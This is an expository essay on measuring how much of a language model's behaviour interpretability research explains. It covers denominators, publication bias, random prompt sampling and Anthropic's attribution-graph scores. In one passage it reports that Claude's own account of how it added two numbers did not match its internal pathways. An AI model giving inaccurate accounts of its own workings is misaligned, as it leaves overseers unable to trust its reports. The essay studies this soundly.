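# Estimating how much of a language model's behaviour is mechanistically understood

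## What a fraction of understanding is a fraction of

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the training procedure, and training sets the very many numbers inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers how the network produces its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

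Researchers have published many detailed accounts of how a particular model does a particular thing, but these accounts alone don't show how much of the model remains unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warns that it may widen as models grow. It would be useful to put a number on that gap, so that researchers could say they understand 5% of a model, or 60%. Such a number is a fraction understood, meaning the share of a stated total for which an explanation meets a stated standard. That total is the denominator, and people who quote these numbers often leave it out.

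### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In simplified form:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token's position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and f(l) is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward layer) adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because every part adds to the same stream, later parts can use what earlier parts added.

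An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each token before it, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Heads, neurons and MLP layers are components, meaning parts defined by the architecture, so anyone with the model's specification can count them.

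After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of how well it predicts is cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

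### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A model's components are easy to count but hard to interpret. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several different things, and that whole layers look too coarse to be the natural unit. A common explanation for why neurons respond this way is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

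Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input), each meant to represent one concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few active features in a very large set. The reconstruction is inexact, and researchers choose the size of the set.

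A circuit is a set of components or features, with their connections, that someone claims carries out a behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, in which two connected attention heads continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. The first head has already stored, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". The second head finds this information and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

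Researchers test a claim of this sort by ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what depends on that part. The result is harder to interpret when nothing breaks, because another part may have taken over. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, remarks in Pushkin's podcast interview *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025) that one can knock random parts out of these models and they still get the job done somehow.

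A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which researchers have swapped some layers for more interpretable substitutes, usually built from features. They can then trace how one feature influences another on a given prompt. Error nodes in the trace represent whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce, and researchers can't interpret them.

### The general form of the estimate

Every estimate of the fraction understood can take the form of a weighted average:

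U = Σ w(x)·s(x) / Σ w(x)

Researchers draw the items x from a sampling frame, the full list or distribution of things to be explained. The frame might be a month of user prompts or all the attention heads in a model. The weight w(x) is how much an item counts. The score s(x) runs from 0, for an item that nobody can explain, to 1, for an item whose explanation fully meets the standard. With equal weights and a yes-or-no standard, U is the number of explained items divided by the total number of items.

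"We understand 40% of the model" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which items are counted, how they are weighted, and what standard an item must meet to count as understood. Two people who make these choices differently can report very different percentages from the same body of research without either making a mistake.

The standard is probably the least visible of the three choices. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Even that definition leaves room for disagreement about whether an explanation counts. In the interview with Pushkin, Batson describes asking Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but his team found several pathways running in parallel inside the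 model, one for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. The schoolbook account gives the right output, 95. Someone who scores explanations by whether they predict the output would therefore set s to 1 for this prompt, while someone who scores them by whether they match the internal steps would set it to 0.

The formula also assumes that items can be scored separately. This is mostly harmless for prompts, but it is a real simplification for parts of a network. Two heads that back each other up may both look idle when a researcher ablates them one at a time, and it is not obvious what score either should get.

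### Inputs, parts and performance

The denominators in use fall into three families.

The items can be inputs, either individual prompts or behaviours, which are groups of prompts that call for the same kind of work. This denominator is close to what a user cares about, because it covers the occasions when the model does something. It depends heavily on whose prompts are included. A request that one user in a million makes has almost no weight in a random sample of traffic, but it may be the request that a safety team worries about.

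The items can instead be internal parts, such as heads, neurons or features. Heads and neurons have a known total that does not depend on who uses the model. But if Sharkey and colleagues are right that networks do not naturally divide along those lines, a share of heads is a share of somewhat arbitrary pieces. Features are better candidates for meaningful pieces, but their total is unknown. For all of these, knowing what a part does in one behaviour does not mean knowing everything it does.

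The denominator can also be performance. To measure loss recovered, researchers take the gap in loss between a degraded baseline and the full model, then calculate how much of that gap closes when only the explained components are running. In the formula, the items are predictions, each weighted by its gap in loss. The scores can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because an explanation can do worse than the baseline on some inputs. This measure prevents a hundred trivial parts from outweighing one important part, but it favours whatever affects the loss most, which may not be what researchers wanted to understand.

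### The same knowledge, counted four ways

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A toy model has ten attention heads and no other components worth counting. It has four behaviours, each with its own heads, and its users have sent it 100 prompts. Ablating all ten heads worsens its predictions by a different amount on each kind of prompt.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Heads | Added loss per prompt | Added loss in total |
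|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 75 | 3 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Closing brackets | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Matching verbs to subjects | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Recalling capital cities | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 1.2 (average) | 120 |

Researchers have fully explained the first behaviour and know nothing about the others. The percentage this represents depends on the denominator. They understand 75 of the 100 prompts, or 75%, and 3 of the 10 heads, or 30%. Measured by performance, they understand 50%, because restoring the three explained heads recovers 60 of the 120 units of loss. If every behaviour counts equally, they understand one of four, or 25%.

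If the same model instead serves users who send 20 repeated sequences and 80 questions about capital cities, the share of prompts drops to 20%. The share of the loss gap drops further, to 16 units out of 416, or just under 4%, because the unexplained behaviour also has the larger loss gap per prompt. The share of heads stays at 30%.

The count of parts also depends on how strictly they are scored and what counts as a part. If one of the three explained heads also helps close brackets in a way nobody has described, a strict scorer would count only two of the ten heads as explained. If instead all three heads count as explained, but the model also has an MLP layer with 990 unexplained neurons and each neuron counts as a component, the fraction falls to 3 in 1,000.

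There is therefore no general way to convert one kind of percentage into another. Knowing only that researchers have explained 30% of the heads is not enough to work out what share of the prompts or the loss they have explained. That requires the rest of the table, which nobody has for a real model.

### Public guesses

A few people close to the work have publicly guessed at the share. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, a podcast interview from June 2024, the host asked Amodei whether interpretability research would solve the problem that people do not know how advanced models work. He would not go as far as "solve", and replied, in what seems to be an automatic transcript, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work." He did not say what the 3% was a share of, but he went straight on to discuss features, saying that Anthropic had probably found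 only a small fraction of them and did not yet understand how they interact to produce the behaviour people see.

Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of the time, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet has at least a billion, the share found is around 3% or lower. The match with the spoken guess is suggestive, but Amodei does not connect the two, and the billion is itself a guess. The 3% also gives every feature the same weight. Batson told Pushkin that 30 million features were enough to see a lot of what was going on, though far from everything. That would make sense if a sparse autoencoder first finds the features that are most often active, in which case the share weighted by activity could be well above 3%. Both shares count only features that have been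 found and named, and even a complete list would not explain how features combine.

Other researchers have been warier of giving a percentage. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson was asked how far along the field was and said it was still in elementary school. He also doubted that "solving" interpretability meant much more than solving biology would. His answer is a judgement about the maturity of a science and has no denominator. The figure of about a quarter that Anthropic researchers have given for their tracing work does have a denominator, which is the number of prompts they tried.

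One well-known target comes from Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Wiblin writes that "picking up 90% of the concepts [a model] is using 90% of the time" should help people muddle through, if other techniques fill the gaps. The first 90% is a fraction of the concepts in use at a given moment, and the second is a fraction of moments. If each moment counts equally and no concepts are picked up in the remaining 10% of moments, the target is 81% of concept uses. The target is for detecting concepts, so a monitor could meet it even if nobody knew how the model computed any of them.

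Amodei's essay also gives a count based on circuits. He writes that Anthropic had found "a small number of circuits" by hand, and he expects that a model contains millions. The share of circuits found would then be close to zero, but he does not say how many were found, and the total is a guess.

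## Why counts of published circuits do not give the fraction

Counting published circuits does not give the fraction of a model's behaviour that is understood, because nobody has a list of everything a real model does to divide the count by. Such a list would not be enough, because the published circuits are a heavily filtered selection. Researchers choose which behaviours to work on, fail at some of them, and write up only part of what they did.

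### Attempts, successes and reports

Before a behaviour shows up in the literature as explained, somebody has to attempt it, the attempt has to succeed, and the researchers have to report it. The chance of all this is a product:

P(published) = P(attempted) × P(success, if attempted) × P(reported, if successful)

A count of papers reflects only the product of the three factors. To find how much of a model current methods could explain, we need the middle factor, so we have to divide the product by the other two.

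Suppose the literature contains 25 explained behaviours and researchers publish every success. If they made 30 attempts, they succeeded 83% of the time and may be able to explain most behaviours. If they made 500, they succeeded 5% of the time. The published count would be 25 in both cases. If companies instead keep half of all successes private, there were 50 successes, and the success rate over 500 attempts is 10%.

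Published failures would help to tell these cases apart, but there are few. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), an article on AI governance, AI researchers seldom publish negative results. It gives general reasons: journals reject such studies, writing them up takes time away from other work, and they attract few citations.

Scheel and colleagues, whose figures appear in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), measured how strong this kind of filter can be in psychology. They compared 152 standard papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. If the two groups tested equally plausible hypotheses, and if unpublished studies account for the whole gap, a positive result was about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Both assumptions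 are doubtful. Psychologists may save the guaranteed format for riskier hypotheses, and a flexible analysis can turn a negative result into a positive one before anyone decides whether to publish it.

The psychology figures can still be applied to the invented example. If 25 successes and one failure were published, 96% of the published attempts succeeded. If the true success rate were 44%, there would have been about 57 attempts, including about 31 unpublished failures. There is no evidence that failures go unpublished at the same rate in interpretability, and the rate could be higher or lower.

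The calculation also counts every published success as a real one. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. In 93% of them the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines. Those claims may still be true, but a stricter reader would count far fewer than 93% of the articles as successes.

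Other sciences have partial remedies for this filtering. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) recounts how scientists developed trial registries, preregistration and Registered Reports partly to counter it. One example in interpretability is *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how far circuit findings depend on the analyst's choices. It fixed its analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

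That study also shows how hard it is to define an attempt. It analyses one behaviour in one small model under 15,840 specifications. For 8,279 of these (52.3%), the rule for deciding what belongs in the circuit admitted no circuit. An analyst who tried a handful of specifications and wrote up only one that worked would add a success to the literature and no failures. This may be common, since Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit research as a loop of guessing, testing and revising, and observe that papers rarely show more than the final description. A count can also include the same behaviour many times. Publishing a circuit for each of the remaining 7,561 specifications would add thousands of circuits to the count but at most one explained behaviour.

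### What a complete list of attempts would leave open

Now suppose that a perfect registry exists and everyone can see all the attempts. Let *a* be the share of the total weight that the attempted behaviours carry, and let *s* be the share of that attempted weight that researchers have explained. The fraction understood is then

U = a·s + (1 − a)·t

where *t* is the average score that the unattempted behaviours would get if somebody worked on them. Nobody has, so *t* could be anything from 0 to 1, and all that follows is

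a·s ≤ U ≤ a·s + (1 − a)

In the invented case with 30 attempts, suppose the 30 behaviours account for 6% of the weight in a model's traffic, and the five failures account for half of that. Then *s* is 50%, even though 83% of the attempts succeeded. The lower bound is 0.06 × 0.5, or 3%. The upper bound is 3% plus the unattempted 94%, or 97%.

The gap between the bounds is 1 − *a*, whatever the value of *s*. If the researchers explained the five failures too, the interval would move to between 6% and 100% but stay the same width. To shrink it to ten percentage points, they would have to attempt behaviours that carry 90% of the weight, which would be hard if much of the weight is spread over many rare behaviours.

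Counting every unattempted behaviour as not understood makes *t* zero and the answer 3%. This definition is legitimate, and anyone who uses it should say so, but the resulting number mostly measures how much work people have done. It would be just as low for a model that was easy to understand but that few people had studied. Even under this definition, 3% may be too low, because a mechanism that researchers explained for one behaviour may do the same job in others that nobody has checked.

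An assumption about how researchers chose which behaviours to study narrows the interval much faster than additional successes do. If they picked behaviours that are at least as easy as the rest, *t* is no higher than *s*, and U lies between 3% and 50%. If they had drawn the behaviours at random, *t* would be close to *s* apart from sampling error, and U would be near 50%.

### How researchers choose what to explain

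Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and to study mechanistically. They call this common practice "streetlight interpretability", presumably after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In their view, it gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task.

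Some of this selection comes from the method itself. To study a circuit task, a researcher needs a behaviour that people can name and a supply of prompts that call for it. Each prompt also needs a counterfactual, an altered version whose activations the researcher can swap in to see what changes. The best-known circuit task, indirect object identification (IOI), meets these requirements easily. Given "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed a letter to", the model should continue with "Ann". For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 instances of IOI in which every name was a single token. It is much less clear how to meet the same requirements for a behaviour such as choosing the tone of a condolence letter.

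The model must also be good at the task, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism of something it can't do. This matters most for small models. Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a much-studied model with 117 million parameters, and it completed 92% of the IOI prompts correctly. It scored 9% on subtraction, 6% on simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, 3% on school science questions and 0% on addition. IOI is therefore the only task in their benchmark that a researcher could sensibly study in GPT-2 small.

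Sharkey and colleagues say that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, citing a 2023 Google DeepMind project on factual recall. The team gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and had it supply each athlete's sport. The team wanted to understand, neuron by neuron, how the early MLP layers get from a name to a sport.

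The team traced the lookup of an athlete's sport to five MLP layers. With most of the rest of the network cut away, the model still recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The sport was readable as a direction in the activations after those layers, but the team could not work out how the neurons inside them produced it. One hypothesis was that the earlier layers turn each name into a nearly unique code, like a hash, and the later layers look the code up. If so, the sport should have been unreadable during the coding. A simple classifier instead read it increasingly well from layer to layer, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The team essentially gave up after six or seven person-months, though they said they were nowhere near able to rule out an explanation.

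This supports the suspicion that *t* is below *s*, but it is weak evidence about how far below. It is only one project, and the team picked factual recall because they expected the mechanism to be spread over many neurons, which makes circuits hard to read. IOI may be near the easy end of the range and factual recall near the hard end, and a researcher can't get an average from two behaviours chosen that way. The verdict also depends on the standard, since someone who asks only which layers do the lookup and what they deliver could count the project as a success.

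It is also a rare case of a team publishing its failure at length, yet the team still left some failures out of the write-up. It mentioned in one sentence that toy models of memorisation were no easier to interpret. A commenter who could not find those experiments later reported, from private correspondence with the team, that it had omitted them because the results were uniformly negative.

### The tasks that keep coming back

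Three lists give some idea of how narrow the attempted set is. The survey by Rai and colleagues has a table of seven circuits, which they note is incomplete. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which is about checking interpretability research by running its code, includes ten published tasks for replication. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has four tasks.

| Task | Rai and colleagues | *The Story is Not the Science* | Mueller and colleagues |
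|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naming the next argument in a Python docstring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picking a year later than a given year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tasks on this list only | Gender bias; subject–verb agreement | Acronyms; pronouns; copy suppression; modular addition; balanced brackets; largest number in a list | Multiple choice about colours; school science questions |
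| Total | 7 | 10 | 4 |

The 21 entries cover 15 different tasks, and IOI is on all three lists. Some of the overlap is intentional. Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic because others had studied them so much. Researchers have certainly attempted more than 15 tasks across the whole literature, but most of these are narrow, and several are tasks that chatbot users would seldom set. The lists also don't weight the tasks, so *a* remains unknown even for these 15.

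The seven circuits in the survey come from five different models: a two-layer toy model, a four-layer toy model, GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and the much larger Llama 3 8B. The fraction understood refers to a single model, so adding up circuits from different models does not give it.

Adding up published circuits would make more sense if circuits carried over from model to model, and some parts of them do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that induction heads are good candidates for this, because researchers have found them in models of various sizes and they develop at similar points in training. He tested a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. In all four sizes these heads tended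 to appear after roughly 1,000 training steps, though their positions in the network varied more. He measured where the heads attend, which he says is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

However, Rai and colleagues report that two models trained on modular addition from different starting points can learn qualitatively different circuits. Trott thinks the field has no settled principles for deciding what a representative sample of language models would be. It would therefore be rash to assume that a current commercial model has the same circuits as GPT-2, or that it has none of them.

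### Existence proofs and tests of method

Researchers who publish case studies can fairly say that they never meant to estimate a fraction. A circuit can serve as an existence proof. Explaining how a trained network carries out even one behaviour shows that such networks are not completely opaque, however the behaviour was chosen. For example, Rai and colleagues cite a circuit for multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to show that circuit-finding techniques can work at that size.

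Reusing a task also makes sense when the aim is to test a method. *Explanation Multiplicity* justifies its use of IOI in GPT-2 small on the ground that earlier work used the same scale and the aim is to compare results. Sharkey and colleagues compare such standard cases to fruit flies and mice in biology, which let scientists check new results against old ones. Common tasks can also produce unwelcome results that separate case studies might have missed. Mueller and colleagues found, on their own set of common tasks, that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model uses.

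I think, a critic might add, that this defence is right as far as it goes.

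## Sampling prompts at random

If researchers draw prompts at random from a defined collection and try to explain the model's behaviour on each one, the share they explain estimates the share they could explain in the whole collection. Because the sample is random, they don't have to guess how the prompts they didn't try would have gone.

Researchers choose a body of text as the sampling frame, such as a month of a chatbot's conversations. They draw passages from it and pick one token at random in each passage as the target. The text before the target is the prompt. For each prompt, they explain how the model arrived at its prediction for the next token, and a grader decides whether the explanation meets a standard the researchers set beforehand. The estimate is the fraction of prompts whose explanations pass, with an interval for sampling error.

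Failed prompts must stay in the sample and score zero, even if the software ran out of memory on a long prompt or a researcher gave up after two hours. A team that explained 25 of 100 prompts and then dropped ten of the failed ones would report 28% instead of 25%. Replacing failed prompts with easier ones would be worse, because it would bring back the selection bias that random sampling removes.

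The team also has to choose between drawing tokens uniformly from the whole collection, which gives long conversations more weight, and drawing a conversation first and then one token from it, which gives every conversation equal weight. Either method is fine, but the percentages will differ if long conversations are harder to explain.

### Which prompts, and how much each one counts

Web text is the easiest sampling frame to obtain, because anyone can download large public collections of it. It resembles the text developers first train a model on, but much of it is unlike anything a user would ask for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists some prompts sampled from such a collection. One seems to come from a patent and stops just before the word "coupled" in a description of an optical fibre. To develop their method, the researchers wrote very different prompts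 by hand, including one where the model has to give the opposite of "hot".

Chat logs better reflect how people use a model, and the model itself wrote many of the target tokens. But most logs are private, so outsiders can't repeat the sampling.

Agent transcripts are records of a model working through a task with tools such as file search or code execution. Most of their tokens may be file contents and routine code, while a few determine what the agent does next. For example, if a transcript has 20,000 tokens and the agent chooses a tool 40 times, a token drawn uniformly at random has a 1 in 500 chance of being the first token of one of those choices. A researcher studying the agent's decisions should list them and sample from that list.

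Even within one collection, the share explained depends on which tokens are eligible and how they are weighted. In the invented collection below, that share falls as the tokens get harder to predict.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Average loss | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted correctly, with at least 80% confidence | 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| Predicted correctly, with less confidence | 20% | 0.8 | 25% |
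| Predicted wrongly | 30% | 4.0 | 5% |

Counting all tokens equally gives 36.5%. Counting only the middle row, on the grounds that the first is too easy and the last contains mistakes, gives 25%. Weighting every token by its loss gives about 9%, because the wrongly predicted tokens carry 85% of the loss. This weighting is a little odd as a measure of understanding, since some of the loss comes from text that nobody could have predicted. But leaving out the wrong predictions is also a problem, because they may be what a safety team most wants explained.

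Weighting requests by their stakes requires a different sampling method. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a cyberattack, a random sample of 100 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of these. Researchers can instead sample 100 ordinary requests and 50 dangerous ones separately, then combine the shares they can explain in each group using whatever weights they choose. If they explain 30% of the ordinary requests and 4% of the dangerous ones, the average weighted by frequency is still about 30%. If they give the dangerous requests half the weight, it is 17%. The choice of weights is a value judgement, so they should also publish the two shares separately.

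### Anthropic's quarter

The best-known success rate for explaining individual prompts comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The researchers write that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried".

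This was not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or a rule for what counts as satisfying, and they warn that the share is hard to quantify precisely. They call the cases they highlighted "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools.

The figure for ordinary chat traffic could be higher or lower than a quarter. Some of the prompts were short and built to isolate one skill, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. These are probably easier than most real requests. Others were rhyming couplets and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), which are probably harder than the routine text that makes up much of any random sample.

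Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, the findings they highlight capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In terms of the general formula, they gave a prompt a score of 1 if it yielded satisfying insight, but a stricter grader might have given the same prompt 0.1.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows another difficulty in its study of rhyming couplets. In about half the poems it examined, it found features for the rhyming word already active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the ending. In the other half, either the tools missed the plan or the model had not made one. If understanding a poem means finding a plan, a poem written without one counts as a failure even though there was nothing to find. A better standard would give credit for explaining whatever the model did.

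### Building a graph, and how it fails

Lindsey and colleagues used the method that Ameisen and colleagues describe. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to replace a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both errors in reproducing the MLP outputs and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million, with 88 active.

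On a normalised scale where 0% is perfect, the copies' average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as error nodes and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. The researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output, and these contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Freezing the attention patterns removes the other nonlinear steps, so the contributions to a feature add up to its input.

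A person then has to read the graph, which usually means pruning it and grouping similar features by hand. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, describes them as a source of hypotheses about circuits, which researchers can check by intervening on the model. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though validation can take longer.

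Sometimes the important steps are in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with its letters scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder is likely to do badly on prompts unlike typical text. The success rate should therefore drop in a sampling frame with many unusual prompts, even if the model's own mechanisms are no more complicated on those prompts.

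The graphs show only active features, so they leave out features whose suppression helps explain the model's behaviour. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are on by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of them. This works when the researcher already has a hypothesis to test, but it helps less with a randomly drawn prompt, where the missing feature could be any of tens of millions.

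Other graphs are too complicated. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and pruning often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The features may also be narrower than the concepts a person would use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. An explanation of one prompt may therefore need much more work before it covers another, even when the model completes both with the same word.

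The remaining kind of failure comes from freezing the attention patterns. It affects the scores as well as the explanations, so it is easier to describe once the reader understands the scores.

### A random sample with an automatic grade

Ameisen and colleagues did sample at random when they tested their tools automatically. They took short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books, and chose target tokens at random. To filter out what they call "boring" tokens, they kept only those that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This sampling method corresponds to the middle row of the invented table above.

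For each prompt, the researchers replaced all the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, without error nodes, and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. With the 10-million-feature transcoder, it stayed the same on 50% of the prompts. The test is demanding because small errors can compound from layer to layer.

Including the confident predictions would probably raise the 50%, and including the wrong ones would probably lower it. A prompt counted as a match without anyone looking at the features, and two networks can agree on a token for different reasons. A mismatch doesn't rule out a useful graph either, because the graphs include error nodes. The 50% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of prompts that a person could explain. It also comes from a different model than the quarter, so multiplying the two to get "an eighth understood" would be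 meaningless.

### Scoring the graph itself

A match is all or nothing, but Ameisen and colleagues also use two scores that give partial credit, completeness and replacement. Both measure how much of the influence on the output comes through error nodes.

The calculation starts with a table A that has a row and a column for every node. The entry A(t, s) is the absolute value of the edge from node s to node t, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into t. It is the share of t's direct input that comes from s. Each row adds up to 1, except for the rows of nodes that receive no input, which are the error nodes and the embeddings (the model's initial vectors for the prompt's tokens).

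A covers paths of one step. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the indirect influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the layers, so no path can loop. The row of B for the output token lists how strongly every other node influences it, directly or indirectly. If the graph has several possible output tokens, their rows are averaged, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

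The replacement score R is the sum of that row over the embeddings. Any influence traced backwards leads to either an embedding or an error node, so R is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt, and 1 − R is the share that starts in error nodes.

The completeness score C looks at one step at a time. For each node t that receives input, let e(t) be the share of its direct input that comes from error nodes, and let v(t) be its influence on the output, with v = 1 for the output itself. Then

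C = Σ v(t)·(1 − e(t)) / Σ v(t)

In a made-up graph with one feature, the output gets 70% of its input from the feature, 20% from an embedding and 10% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its input from the embedding and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, while the completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 1.7, or about 0.78. Longer paths widen the difference. If every node got 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness would be 0.9 at any path length, but only 59% of the influence would remain five steps back.

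Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. Both scores come from one example graph, apparently for a hand-written prompt about contacting a patent examiner that ends in "telephone". The researchers plotted averages separately, for a random set of 260 prompts. On the same example graph's prompt, a set of transcoders that each cover a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The steps were about as complete, but much less of the influence could be traced back to the prompt, probably because the paths were longer. On another example prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with the single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

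Both scores count a feature that nobody can interpret the same as one with an obvious meaning. Because they use absolute values, they also count two large inputs that cancel each other out as much as two that add up. The scores are best read as the share of the traced influence that the transcoder represents, which is a precondition for understanding it.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because the nodes that researchers remove count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues say they can generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing completeness by only 20%. They give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

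| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can probably understand 27 nodes, but they account for much less than 236 do. The diagrams in the two papers are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic.

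The researchers also tested whether the graphs were true of the original model. They ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in exactly the right order. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph with perfect completeness could therefore still be wrong about the later effects of a step.

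### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs include the information that attention heads copy between positions, but they take each head's choice of where to look as given.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because the name occurred earlier. It leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word and not another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

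The graph has no node or edge for how the model chooses where to attend, so this step is missing from both the explained part and the total. That is worse for measurement than an error node, which lowers the score and so makes the gap visible. A graph could have a replacement score close to 1 on the Aunt Sally prompt and still leave out the main step. The 50% match rate has a similar limit, since the replacement model in that test runs the original attention layers unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is the key step on a wide variety of prompts, but they don't estimate how many.

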